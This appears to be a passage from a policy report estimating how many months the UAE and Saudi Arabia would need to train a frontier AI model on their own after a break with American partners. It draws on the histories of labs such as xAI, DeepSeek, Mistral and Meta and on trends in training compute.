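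Working partnerships transfer more know-how than shareholdings do. The American developer Reflection AI is teaching Humain's staff how to tune and improve ALLaM, Amin told Martin. According to The Datatech Times, a deal to customise models was still only being explored in early September. Humain's separate agreement with Mistral, a French company, might survive a break with Washington. For lasting benefits, Riyadh should care more about what its engineers are allowed to do in these projects than about the size of its stakes.

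### Could AI agents stand in for the missing researchers?

AI agents now do a large part of the work at the leading labs. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) says Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026. In September Anthropic said Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development work, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind the figure. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that people had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

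These are the companies' own measurements, and outside evidence is thinner. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished conference papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A repeat of one case with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome. Two cases can't settle the matter, and newer models have come out since. Still, the agents succeeded at engineering, which is easier to hire for, and failed at the part of research that the Gulf lacks.

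However, a follower needs less original research than a leader. Much of a Gulf team's work would be reimplementing published methods, adapting code to new chips and tracing faults, which is closer to the engineering that the agents did well. With good agents, a core of 30 experienced people might do what took 100 a few years ago. Without those people, agents would produce many plausible experiments, but nobody could judge which were worth running on 35,000 chips.

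Access to American agents is the other difficulty. OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit customers from using their services to build competing models, so they could object even while the partnerships last. The US government can also cut access, as it did in June 2026 when it required a licence before any foreign person could use Anthropic's most advanced models. Legal commentators quoted by Woodward and Rogoyski called this the first use of export controls against access to a running model. The government is unlikely to be gentler with a state that has just broken with it. In a service cutoff or a hostile break, the Gulf states would probably lose the best American agents within days.

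Open-weight agents would keep working, and Amin told Martin that such models are his short-term strategy for guaranteeing sovereignty. They trail the best closed models most on long tasks. In July 2026, British and American government evaluators tested Kimi K3 on a simulated attack on a company network, whose 32 steps would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, Kimi K3 completed 17 steps in a typical attempt, while the leading American models completed 28.5. It finished the whole attack once in ten tries, compared with six or seven times for the strongest closed models. Hacking differs from model training, and the evaluators had turned off the American models' safeguards, but both hacking and training involve long chains of technical steps in which one mistake can ruin the rest.

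An agent saved at the moment of a break would also fall behind the leaders' agents. If Anthropic's ratings are roughly right, Claude went from leading almost none of the company's research to leading a quarter of it in six months. A Gulf lab whose agents were six months older than its rivals' might therefore get very little of the benefit, unless a Chinese company released better ones in the meantime.

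## How long have new labs elsewhere taken to reach the frontier?

xAI took 23 months from its incorporation to a model nearly as good as the best in the world. Other new labs whose founders came from leading developers got that close in 15 to 24 months. Most newcomers without such founders have never managed it, although the Chinese company DeepSeek did so in 18 months. Meta needed only nine months in 2025 and 2026, but it was rebuilding a large existing lab.

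### Measuring the gap

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks into one score. GPT-4 scored about 126 on its release in March 2023, and GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. According to Epoch AI, the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, or about 1.2 points a month. Each gap below is the difference between a model's score and the best score among models already released, converted to months at that rate. Epoch's margin of error is several points, so a difference of two months between labs means little.

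These are backward-looking gaps. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* defines a backward-looking gap as the time since the leaders reached the laggard's present level, and a forward-looking gap as the time the laggard will need to reach the leaders' present level. A lab eight months behind by the first measure might need two years to match today's best model, or might never match it. Breakout time is forward-looking, so the useful evidence is how long new labs took to reach the frontier.

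### xAI

Musk and the manager of his family office registered xAI in Nevada in March 2023. Metz and McBride (2023), in *Elon Musk unveils A.I. startup with execs from DeepMind and Microsoft*, report that the company announced a team of 12 men, including Musk, that July. Most had worked at Google or DeepMind. One of them, Jimmy Ba, had co-written the paper on Adam, a standard method for adjusting a network's parameters during training. By November the staff also included people from OpenAI, Tesla and Meta, according to Fortune (2023). Musk had reportedly bought thousands of Nvidia chips before the company was publicly known.

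xAI first came close after 17 months. Grok 2, released in August 2024, scored about the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model at the time, although Epoch's score is for an update from December. OpenAI then released its first reasoning models in September, and the top score jumped by more than six points.

xAI answered with a very large cluster. It turned a disused Electrolux factory in Memphis into the Colossus data centre in 122 days, according to Time (2025), and soon doubled it to 200,000 GPUs. SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk’s xAI unveils Grok-3 with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2025) reports that Colossus opened in September 2024 with 100,000 H100s, and that Grok 3 used 10 to 15 times the compute of Grok 2. Grok 3 came out in February 2025, five months after Colossus opened. It scored 139 on the ECI, against 143 for OpenAI's o1, a gap of about three months. *Grok 3 Scales Up* gives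 results that favour xAI more: 85 per cent on a set of graduate-level science questions, against 80 per cent for the best rival.

Grok 4 matched OpenAI's o3 on the ECI in July 2025, but by April 2026 xAI's Grok 4.3 was about eight months behind. In August, *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026), from the renamed company SpaceXAI, claimed a score equal to GPT-5.6 Sol's on another index. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026), Musk had conceded by November that his unreleased Grok 4.8 was "not as good" as Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released in September.

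A shortage of chips probably doesn't explain this. The programmer Simon Willison reports that Anthropic made a deal in 2026 to use all the capacity of Colossus, and a lab badly short of computing power would be unlikely to rent its best-known cluster to a competitor.

### Meta's restart

Meta had hundreds of thousands of AI chips when it released Llama 4 in April 2025, but the better of the two models, Maverick, was 12 points, or about ten months, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Epoch AI estimates that training Maverick took 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about the same as pre-training K2-Horizon's flagship. Meta could have done a run of that size in a few days, so a shortage of chips did not hold Llama 4 back.

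In June 2025 Mark Zuckerberg announced Meta Superintelligence Labs, a new unit led by Alexandr Wang, the head of the data company Scale AI. Meta had paid $14.3 billion for a stake in Scale, according to The Next Web's *Meta’s Muse Spark is here* (2026), and it hired researchers from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on very high pay. The unit's first model, Muse Spark, came out on 8 April 2026 and was about three months behind the best model on the ECI.

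Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports that the team rebuilt its pre-training software in those nine months, changing the model design, the optimisation and the choice of data. According to Meta's tests on a series of small models, a method the K2 team also used, the new recipe could match Maverick with less than a tenth of the compute. The team also worked with more than 1,000 physicians to prepare training data for health questions. Meta admits, and *Life After Llama* also notes, that the model remained weak at coding and long agentic tasks.

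Money and experienced people clearly helped, but the new unit also had Meta's data centres, its engineers and years of work on Llama. The rebuilding was still untidy. According to Fortune (2026), Meta created a second AI engineering group under another executive in March 2026, which observers took as Zuckerberg hedging his bet on Wang. Meta seems to have stayed fairly close to the frontier since then. On Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, a test of tax work, Meta's later model Muse Wonder passed 6 per cent of attempts, compared with 10.8 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 4.8 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. That is one narrow test from a company that sells training data, so it can't settle the ranking.

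### DeepSeek and Xiaomi

The hedge fund High-Flyer founded DeepSeek in Hangzhou in July 2023. Its owner, Liang Wenfeng, hired mainly recent graduates of Chinese universities. DeepSeek began with chips and engineers who knew them, because High-Flyer had built a cluster of about 10,000 A100s for its own research before the United States restricted exports of such chips in October 2022.

DeepSeek's V2 model, released in May 2024, scored about the same as GPT-4 had 14 months earlier. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, released in January 2025, scored three points below o1, a lag of about three months. The company reached that point 18 months after its founding, with far less compute than its American rivals.

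Epoch AI describes three ways for a lab with little compute to keep up. It can invent better methods faster than labs with more compute, copy their innovations, or train on text their models generate. Only the first could put it ahead of the leaders. DeepSeek's later record fits that account, because it has stayed near the frontier without overtaking them. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

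Estimates of how far DeepSeek's V4 Pro, released in April 2026, trailed the frontier range from three to about ten months. DeepSeek estimated three to six months in its own paper, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, found a gap of about eight months and judged the model similar to GPT-5. The gap is about ten months on the ECI. CAISI chose its tests in advance, including two that were not public. On one of these, which involves rewriting programs in another language, V4 Pro scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78.

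Xiaomi, the phone maker, formed a language-model team in April 2023 but released little of note for two years. By late 2024 it was reportedly building a cluster of 10,000 GPUs and recruiting Luo Fuli, a core developer at DeepSeek, according to Pandaily's *Ex-DeepSeek Core Developer Luo Fuli Joins Xiaomi to Lead MiMo Team* (2025). She confirmed in November 2025 that she was running the team. Wikipedia's *Xiaomi MiMo* dates the first MiMo model, with 7 billion parameters, to April 2025 and MiMo-V2.5-Pro to April 2026. Between those releases, Xiaomi reported that MiMo-V2-Pro ranked eighth in the world on the Artificial Analysis index and second among Chinese models. If the usual gap between Chinese models and the frontier applies, Xiaomi was about seven months behind, or slightly more.

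Its team has only about 100 people, according to The Standard's *Xiaomi open sources MiMo V25 Pro model under MIT license topping benchmarks*. *Agent Frameworks Unlock 10x Research Speed*, an unofficial summary of an interview with Luo, says that only 20 to 40 of them worked on the core training software and that most had no experience of large models when they joined. They took one to four months to become useful. These numbers are second-hand and may be unreliable, but they suggest that one leader from a strong lab can train capable beginners quickly.

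Xiaomi also did this without a huge cluster. It trained the smaller MiMo-V2.5, with 15 billion active parameters, on 48 trillion tokens. That took about 4.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the rule of six FLOP per parameter per token, twice the pre-training compute of K2-Horizon's flagship.

### Mistral and the labs that stopped

Arthur Mensch of DeepMind and two researchers from Meta's Llama team, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, founded Mistral in Paris in April 2023. They released a good small model within five months. Mistral Large 2 followed in July 2024 and scored within two points of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although Epoch tested a slightly later version. Mistral Large 2 took about as much compute to train as GPT-4.

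Mistral could get that close with a GPT-4-sized run because the frontier had hardly moved. GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was only four points better after 15 months. The pace more than doubled once reasoning models arrived. Mistral Medium 3, in May 2025, was about ten months behind o3. If it had still been Mistral's best model in February 2026, the gap would have been about 18 months. The actual gap was smaller if Mistral Large 3, released in December 2025, is much better.

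Inflection AI came close to the frontier in two years, then stopped pursuing it. Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, both from DeepMind, started it in March 2022 with the investor Reid Hoffman. It raised $1.3 billion in 2023 and planned a cluster of 22,000 H100s. In March 2024 it released Inflection-2.5, which by its own tests was nearly as good as GPT-4 with 40 per cent of the training compute. Less than two weeks later, Microsoft hired Suleyman, Simonyan and most of their staff, and Inflection turned to selling AI services to businesses. It had few paying customers and would have needed billions more for the next training run.

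01.AI was further behind the frontier when it gave up. Kai-Fu Lee, who once ran Google's business in China, founded it in 2023. Its Yi-34B model, released that November, scored 117 on the index, slightly below GPT-3.5 and eight points below GPT-4, according to Epoch AI. In January 2025 Lee said the company would stop pursuing the largest models, and some of its staff moved to a joint laboratory with Alibaba.

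### South Korea and India

In August 2025 South Korea's science ministry chose five teams to build national models and set a target of 95 per cent of the performance of the world's best. Naver, SK Telecom, LG, the start-up Upstage and the AI unit of the games company NC led the teams. In January 2026 the ministry dropped Naver and NC. Naver had used part of Alibaba's Qwen in its model, so it failed the requirement to build from scratch. LG's entry, K-EXAONE, has 236 billion parameters, and LG reported that it ranked seventh among open-weight models on the Artificial Analysis index. LG had trained its first large language model in 2021, more than four years before K-EXAONE.

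India's government chose the start-up Sarvam AI in April 2025 and promised it 4,096 H100s for six months. Ten months later, in February 2026, Sarvam released models of 30 and 105 billion parameters. One of its founders said the larger one beat DeepSeek's R1 on most benchmarks, but R1 was a year old by then. Even if he was right, Sarvam was well over a year behind the best closed models.

Both programmes show that a government can get a respectable model trained domestically within a year if it backs an existing team. Neither had produced a frontier model by early 2026, and the Indian allocation was too small to train one.

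### The cases side by side

| Lab | Start | Leading staff came from | Chips | First competitive model | Months taken | Gap at that release | Latest gap found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | March 2023 | Google, DeepMind, OpenAI | 100,000 H100s from September 2024 | Grok 3, February 2025 | 23 | 3 months | 8 months (April 2026) |
| Meta's new lab | June 2025 | Scale AI, OpenAI, Google, Meta | Hundreds of thousands | Muse Spark, April 2026 | 9 | 3 months | 3 months (April 2026) |
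| Mistral | April 2023 | DeepMind, Meta | Rented clusters | Mistral Large 2, July 2024 | 15 | About 3 months | 10 months (May 2025) |
| Inflection | March 2022 | DeepMind | 22,000 H100s planned | Inflection-2.5, March 2024 | 24 | Close to GPT-4, by its own tests | Stopped, March 2024 |
| DeepSeek | July 2023 | High-Flyer, Chinese universities | About 10,000 A100s, then H800s | R1, January 2025 | 18 | 3 months | 8–10 months (April 2026) |
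| Xiaomi | April 2023 | Xiaomi, later DeepSeek | 10,000 GPUs, reportedly | MiMo-V2.5-Pro, April 2026 | 36 | About 7 months | About 7 months (April 2026) |
| 01.AI | 2023 | Chinese technology companies | Unknown | None | – | – | Stopped, January 2025 |
| LG | 2020 | LG | Own and state-supported | None by January 2026 | – | – | Seventh among open-weight models, by its own account |
| Sarvam | 2023 | Indian universities and industry | 4,096 H100s | None by February 2026 | – | – | More than a year |

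The gap for Mistral Large 2 is based on the slower pace of progress at the time, about six points a year. At the present pace, the same difference in points would be a gap of about a month.

**Having veterans of leading labs** is the factor most consistently associated with speed. The four labs that started with a group of them all had a competitive model within 24 months. Of the other five, only DeepSeek came within three months of the frontier, and Xiaomi improved quickest after it recruited from DeepSeek. But there are only nine cases, and veterans bring other advantages. Investors gave xAI, Mistral and Inflection large sums because of who the founders were, so it is unclear how much of those labs' speed came from skill and how much from money.

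Employment history is also a crude measure of skill. Llama 4 disappointed only a year after Meta had trained the well-regarded Llama 3. Some of the people behind the first Llama model, including two of Mistral's founders, had left long before Llama 4. The success of a lab's next run probably depends on whether the people who made the decisions in its last good run are still there.

**Chips** matter more for staying near the frontier than for reaching it. DeepSeek got close with few chips, while Llama 4 fell short despite Meta having plenty. Mistral and DeepSeek then both fell back as the leaders' training runs grew. xAI fell back too, even with one of the largest clusters in the world, so chips were not enough to keep it there. But chips can quickly help a team that is ready for them. xAI spent 18 months building Grok 1 and Grok 2 before its Colossus cluster opened, then needed only five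 more months for Grok 3.

**A parent company** mainly helps a lab get started faster. High-Flyer supplied DeepSeek with a working cluster, and Xiaomi could pay for one out of phone sales. xAI drew on Musk's other companies, and Musk credits Starlink engineers with part of its new training software. But LG's lab has had a rich parent throughout and is still well behind the frontier.

### The labs missing from the table

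The table suffers from survivorship bias, because labs that spent two years on a poor model, or never released one, leave little evidence. The Epoch list that includes Yi-34B gives an idea of the missing cases. It contains models released in 2023 by 01.AI, Baichuan, Databricks, MosaicML, Salesforce, Stability AI and Abu Dhabi's TII. By the end of 2025, none of the seven had a model on the list that scored as high as GPT-4 had in March 2023. TII's Falcon-180B scored 111, well below GPT-3.5.

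Some of those organisations never aimed for the frontier, so they don't all count as failures. Still, the average time taken by labs that reached the frontier is little guide to a new lab's chance of reaching it. DeepSeek's 18 months is especially easy to misuse because it is the best result among many Chinese start-ups that tried at about the same time.

### None of these labs was cut off

All the labs in the table could buy or rent American chips during the period it covers, and most could hire anyone they could afford. They had Nvidia's updates and engineers, and labs outside China could order replacements for broken parts. Their histories therefore provide almost no direct evidence about a lab that has lost its American suppliers.

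DeepSeek is the closest comparison because it worked under export controls, but those controls had gaps. It kept the A100s that High-Flyer had already bought. Nvidia could also sell H800s to China until late 2023, and DeepSeek trained V3, the base of R1, on 2,048 of them. DeepSeek ran its own machines from the start, so no American operator could withdraw.

Chinese labs also had advantages that a small country can't easily replace. China has far more AI professionals than either Gulf state, DeepSeek's staff were mostly Chinese citizens who would not have left for another country in a crisis, and several Chinese companies make AI chips. The Standard reports that MiMo-V2.5-Pro ran on chips from seven makers, five of them Chinese, on its first day.

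Even with these advantages, the controls seem to have slowed DeepSeek's growth in compute. Epoch AI estimates that training took 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP for R1 and 9.7 × 10²⁴ for V4 Pro 15 months later, less than a threefold rise. Compute for frontier runs grows fivefold a year, so the leaders' training compute would have risen more than sevenfold in that time. DeepSeek's lag behind the leaders on the ECI grew from about three months to about ten over the same period.

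### The range in months

These cases suggest that a well-funded newcomer led by veterans would need **15 to 24 months** from the decision to start to a model about three months behind the best. Mistral took about 15 months, xAI 23 and Inflection about 24. The upper half of the range is more realistic for a lab starting now, because the frontier barely moved for a year while Mistral and Inflection were catching up, though better AI agents may offset part of that difference. Meta took nine months, but it already had the clusters, the data and a large staff, so it is a poor guide for a newcomer.

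For labs without veterans, the range is **24 to 40 months**, and most labs never reach the frontier. DeepSeek took 18 months, but High-Flyer already had a cluster ready. A new lab that had to spend six months acquiring and setting one up would take about 24. DeepSeek took more than three years if counted from High-Flyer's work on its cluster in 2021. Xiaomi took 36 months and was still about seven months behind the frontier.

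## How quickly could they train a frontier model if the partnerships ended?

I estimate that the UAE would need 9 to 24 months after a supply cutoff to train, on its own machines, a model as good as the best of 2025, 14 to 33 months after a service cutoff, and 18 to 39 months after a hostile break. For Saudi Arabia, I estimate 15 to 30, 21 to 42 and 27 to 48 months, respectively. Neither state could catch up with the frontier itself using the chips it has now, because the leading labs' training runs are growing much faster than a cut-off state could improve its own.

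I made these estimates by adding up separate steps. The evidence on training time is fairly good, but the figures for recruitment after the partnerships end are mostly judgement.

### A fixed target gets cheaper every year

I use the best models of 2025 as a fixed target. One of the strongest, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro from December, scores about 152 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. OpenAI has not published the model's training compute, so I use the largest known training run of that year, Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

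Better methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the compute needed halves about every eight months, a 2.8-fold reduction each year, and Whitfill and colleagues estimate a reduction of about 3.5-fold a year. These figures aren't fully independent, because the first comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, and Whitfill and colleagues present theirs as consistent with it. Ho's team also gave a wide margin of error, from five to 14 months per halving, or 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year.

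The table compares the fixed target with the moving frontier. It assumes an eight-month halving time and fivefold annual growth in frontier runs. It also assumes 35,000 GB300s, the number licensed to G42 in November 2025, running at 35 per cent utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic.

| Date of the run | Compute to match the best of 2025 (10²⁵ FLOP) | Time on 35,000 GB300s | Compute to match the frontier at that date (10²⁵ FLOP) | Time on 35,000 GB300s |
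|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | 11 | 43 days | 100–500 | 1–5 years |
| December 2027 | 4 | 15 days | 500–2,500 | 5–26 years |
| December 2028 | 1.4 | 5 days | 2,500–12,500 | 26–130 years |

The times for the fixed target are underestimates, because reinforcement learning uses chips inefficiently. If half the compute went into reinforcement learning at 10 per cent utilisation, the 15 days in December 2027 would become just over a month. The cluster of about 5,600 B300s that du runs with NextGenAI would need seven months, or nearly two years at the slow end of Ho's range.

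I think the true requirement is lower. K2-Horizon's flagship came close to recent open-weight models with only 0.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP of pre-training. *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025) estimates that Brazil or Mexico could train a usable national model, a less ambitious target, on H100s for $8 million to $14 million.

A cut-off state would benefit from these savings only if other labs kept publishing their methods and its own engineers could apply them. A lab still using 2026 methods in 2028 would need as much compute to reach the target as it would have in 2026.

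### Starting from an open-weight model

A state that wanted a model of 2025 quality for its own use could download one. Open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI, which had earlier estimated three months. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a different index and found that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released 3.4 months before it.

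These short gaps probably understate how far open models trail closed ones. The four-month lag corresponds to eight points on the Capabilities Index, which is about seven months of progress at the frontier's average pace of 14 points a year. The lag also varies with the task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. However, *How far behind are open models?* warns that the first model to pass a threshold has often been lucky, which can make closed models look further ahead than they are because evaluators usually test more of them.

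Even a seven-month lag would put the best open-weight models of mid-2026 level with the closed models of late 2025. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agentic tasks that customers pay Anthropic for. A ministry could have such a model running within weeks of the partnerships ending if it had already saved the weights. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend storing them locally because a government can close a download site. In July 2026 there were reports that Washington was considering limits on access to Chinese open-weight models.

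Further training can improve a downloaded model. *Thomson* (2026) claims a gain of up to seven months of progress from this, with a compute budget that larger labs would spend on small experiments. The result is self-reported and covers only the starting models and subject area the developers chose, though they believe it would hold more widely. If it did, a Gulf team could keep a downloaded model useful for some time after the partnerships ended, but this would not count as independent training.

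### The steps in a breakout

Independent training has six steps, and the early ones can overlap:

breakout time = longest of (cluster, team, data) + experiments + pre-training + post-training

**Getting the cluster under domestic operation** means that local engineers can keep one training job running across all the chips. I allow 3 to 9 months for this after a supply cutoff, and 6 to 12 months after a service cutoff or a hostile break. I don't allow longer for a hostile break because the state would start on clusters it already runs. It would bring seized machines into use later, if at all.

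The two states differ most in **assembling the team**. The K2 team has already trained models that approach the 2025 target, so I allow the UAE only 0 to 3 months after a supply cutoff. After a service cutoff, it would lose the Sunnyvale lab and most of its American staff, and I allow 6 to 18 months to replace them. Saudi Arabia needs to recruit most of its core team, which I estimate would take 6 to 12 months after a supply cutoff and 12 to 24 months after a service cutoff. A hostile break adds about six months in either country, because fewer researchers would move to a place that might be attacked.

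Hiring from leading labs may also bring in less knowledge in future. In *The Moonshot*, an essay on how a coalition of middle powers could build its own frontier lab, Leicht (2026) calls such hiring a "somewhat legal" form of industrial espionage. He expects it to become less effective as labs divide up their secrets internally and AI systems do more of the research.

**Collecting data** takes 2 to 4 months, or 3 to 6 after a break, so it never holds up the rest.

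**Experiments** need a working cluster and at least part of the team. I allow 3 to 6 months for them in the UAE, where the K2 team has recently done this kind of work, and 6 to 9 in Saudi Arabia. Six months of experiments on du's larger cluster would use slightly less compute than the final run. That is within the range Cottier and colleagues found, but at MiniMax's ratio of experiment compute to final-run compute, the experiments alone would take two years. A state with so few chips would have to copy a published design and test little of its own.

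**Pre-training** takes 1 to 3 months and **post-training** 2 to 6, including some failed attempts. The short times assume 35,000 GB300s are running, and the long ones assume about 6,000 B300s. Engineers can build the tasks and graders for post-training during the earlier steps, but this would take at least a year after a service cutoff. In the UAE's quickest case, the tasks and graders would be ready two months after everything else.

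### The estimate for each state

| State and ending | Low (months) | High (months) | Step that dominates | If a team that would stay is already in place (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE, supply cutoff | 9 | 24 | Learning to run one job across the cluster | 9–24 |
| UAE, service cutoff | 14 | 33 | Replacing lost staff | 14–27 |
| UAE, hostile break | 18 | 39 | Replacing lost staff | 14–27 |
| Saudi Arabia, supply cutoff | 15 | 30 | Recruiting a core team | 9–24 |
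| Saudi Arabia, service cutoff | 21 | 42 | Recruiting a core team | 14–27 |
| Saudi Arabia, hostile break | 27 | 48 | Recruiting a core team | 14–27 |

The time other new labs took gives a rough check on these numbers. Labs led by veterans came close to the frontier in 15 to 24 months, and the others took 24 to 40 months if they got there at all. The Saudi figures for a supply cutoff and a service cutoff fall near those two ranges. The UAE's low figure of nine months equals the time Meta needed to rebuild its lab. But those labs were trying to match an advancing frontier and could use any supplier they wanted, while a cut-off Gulf lab would be trying to match an older target with few suppliers.

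The estimate of 9 to 24 months for the UAE looks slow, because K2-Horizon may already match the best models of 2025 on programming and office tasks. Most of that time would go into moving the work onto Emirati machines and closing the gap in science. If the government were satisfied with K2-Horizon's current quality, it could instead repeat the published recipe at home. Training would take du's machines three or four weeks once the cluster was ready, and I would allow 4 to 10 months in all after a supply cutoff.

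The low figures assume that all 35,000 licensed chips in each country are delivered and running when the partnership ends, but neither company has reported that they are. The Saudi high figures assume that the 6,000 B300s Humain planned for late 2026 are running. If the partnership ended before then, the largest Saudi cluster would be KAUST's 2,800 Grace Hoppers, and the final run would take about three years on it. Saudi Arabia could still use that cluster to repeat K2-Horizon's recipe.

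**A resident team** of experienced people would help more than any other preparation. It would cut Saudi Arabia's time after a service cutoff from 21–42 months to 14–27 and remove most of the difference between the two states. The last column of the table applies only if these people stay after the break, so they would have to be citizens or foreigners with strong reasons to remain.

**Rapid chip failure** matters mainly when the cluster is small and the team is slow. Suppose du's larger cluster starts its final run two years after a service cutoff, when reaching the 2025 target would take only two and a half months at the cluster's original capacity. If the cluster lost 10 per cent of its chips a year, the run would take about three months. At IBM's high rate of 5 per cent a month, fewer than a third of the chips would be left, and the run would take eleven months. On a cluster that began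 with 35,000 chips, the same monthly rate would lengthen the run from 12 days to about six weeks.

After a hostile break, governments would have at least a year and a half to respond before the model was finished, longer than the 12 months that the Iran deal's negotiators wanted. That makes seizing the chips a poor route to a frontier model, although a state might seize them for other reasons.

### The frontier keeps moving

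If each year the compute used in frontier training runs grows fivefold and better methods make each FLOP 3.5 times as productive, the leaders' effective compute grows about 17-fold a year. A cut-off lab with the same methods but a fixed stock of chips would gain only 3.5-fold, so each year it would fall behind by a factor of five, or about seven months of the leaders' progress.

By that measure, a 100-day run on 35,000 GB300s would now be 6 to 12 months behind a frontier run. One year after the cutoff, the gap would be 12 to 19 months, and after two years it would be 19 to 26 months. Losing 10 per cent of the chips each year to failures would add less than half a month to the gap annually. If growth in frontier runs slowed to 2.5-fold, the gap would still widen by about five months a year.

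Between R1 and V4 Pro, the leaders' training compute grew faster than DeepSeek's. Under the rule, DeepSeek's lag should have increased by about four months, and it increased by about seven. The rule is bad at predicting the total size of a gap, though. It would put K2-Horizon more than two years behind the frontier, when the real gap on agentic tasks was probably six to nine months. Followers need much less compute than the rule assumes because they learn from the leaders' published work and from released models.

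*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models that kind of learning. A follower advances through its own research and through diffusion from the leader, which closes about 11 per cent of the capability gap each month. Diffusion slows as the follower gets closer, because there is less left to copy. If a Gulf lab did no useful research of its own and the leader advanced at a steady pace, the model implies that the lab would settle about nine months behind, where diffusion would only just keep up with the leader.

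Nine months is close to the lags of both DeepSeek and K2-Horizon, but that may be a coincidence. Rather than measuring the diffusion rate, Gan chose values to fit a scenario in which a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. He also assumes that the follower's compute doubles every six months, which a Gulf state's would not do after a cutoff.

Diffusion could also weaken. Leicht argues that if the American government restricts the best models to a few approved users, followers will no longer be able to train on those models' output or even see what the models can do. Meanwhile, the leaders would have better coding agents than anyone else. The June 2026 restrictions on Anthropic's models were a short-lived example.

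I expect that two years after a cutoff, either state's best model would be nine months to a little over two years behind the frontier. A gap of only nine months would require a capable team and a steady supply of open models from China or elsewhere. Neither state would be likely to get within three months, the standard the successful new labs met. I don't expect either state to catch up with the moving frontier using its present stock of chips, so I can't give a breakout time for that.

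Having more chips before the cutoff would improve the odds. Stargate UAE is planned to reach its full gigawatt around the end of 2028. If frontier runs grew only 2.5-fold a year from the bottom of today's range, the full site could match a frontier run of that time in about 165 days. If they grew fivefold a year, it would need nearly two years, even from the bottom of the range. American companies are due to run much of the site, so the UAE might have to seize it first.

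The UAE might also use chips abroad. *The Gulf sovereignty paradox* reports that the UAE has committed between $35.4 billion and $59 billion to data centres in France. Those sites could help in a supply cutoff if France agreed, but they would probably run on American chips, and Washington could put conditions on supplying those chips. Huawei chips are the other possibility, though switching to them would take at least six months.

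### Other estimates of catch-up time

I know of no published estimate of how quickly a state with American chips could train a frontier model after losing its American partners. The closest estimates are for states or coalitions that keep their suppliers.

Leicht's estimate is the most specific. He imagines the EU, Canada, Australia and perhaps others spending about $500 billion over four years. They would buy about 3 million Blackwell-class chips and hire some 3,000 technical staff, including a senior group of around 150. He expects a rudimentary model, a few months behind the frontier, within months of the first clusters starting up. If things went well, a frontier model would follow within about two years of the project's launch.

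He warns that some of his numbers could be far off. His estimate is more optimistic than mine mainly because his coalition would have about 86 times as many chips as G42's original allowance, and would rent more while it waited for them. He thinks the project would collapse if Washington stopped the sales, so he wants the coalition to threaten to withhold things American chipmakers need, such as Dutch chipmaking machines. The Gulf states can't make a comparable threat within the chip industry.

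Money explains less of the difference. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) projects that a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from $0.5 billion in 2025, and that its cluster will cost $20.6 billion. It concludes that almost no mid-sized economy could keep up alone, but that a group could produce frontier models "in the next few years". Abu Dhabi and Riyadh could afford this, but after a cutoff nobody would sell them the chips.

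Woodward and Rogoyski's view of the moving frontier is closest to mine. They consider independent frontier training unrealistic for states with little existing capability, and expect the gap to widen. They write that a determined state "can always build last year's model", but give no timetable. I am somewhat less confident than they are about last year's model. It would take little compute, but a state that had just lost its staff would need at least a year, and Saudi Arabia would probably need two or more.

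Estimates based on chips alone are much shorter. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a state outside a future treaty that limits the size of training runs. The state was well behind, but it has acquired enough chips for a run at the limit and started building the data centre. Finke assumes that this makes it roughly level with the leaders. The fastest large data centre so far took about four months to build, and the fastest plan for a gigawatt site takes 12, so he recommends that treaty members be able to withdraw at four months' notice.

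An estimate that leaves out the team, the experiments and the post-training resembles a nuclear estimate that counts only the time needed to produce the uranium. Those three parts take up most of the time in my estimate. Epoch AI estimates that a lab needs about half a year to buy tens of thousands of chips and one to two years to build a data centre for hundreds of thousands. A lab faces these delays before it can start training, but a state with a supplier could hire its team in the meantime.

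| Estimate | Who is catching up | Chips | Target | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leicht | A coalition of middle powers | About 3 million, bought over four years | Moving frontier | About two years from launch |
| Abecassis and colleagues | Pooled mid-sized economies | Existing and planned European and other clusters | Moving frontier | "The next few years" |
| Woodward and Rogoyski | A single state with little capability | Imported | Moving frontier | Not realistic |
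| Finke | A lagging state outside a treaty | Enough for a run at the treaty limit | Capped frontier | 4–12 months of construction |
| Gan | A follower six months behind | Doubling every six months | A leader that has stopped | 12 months |
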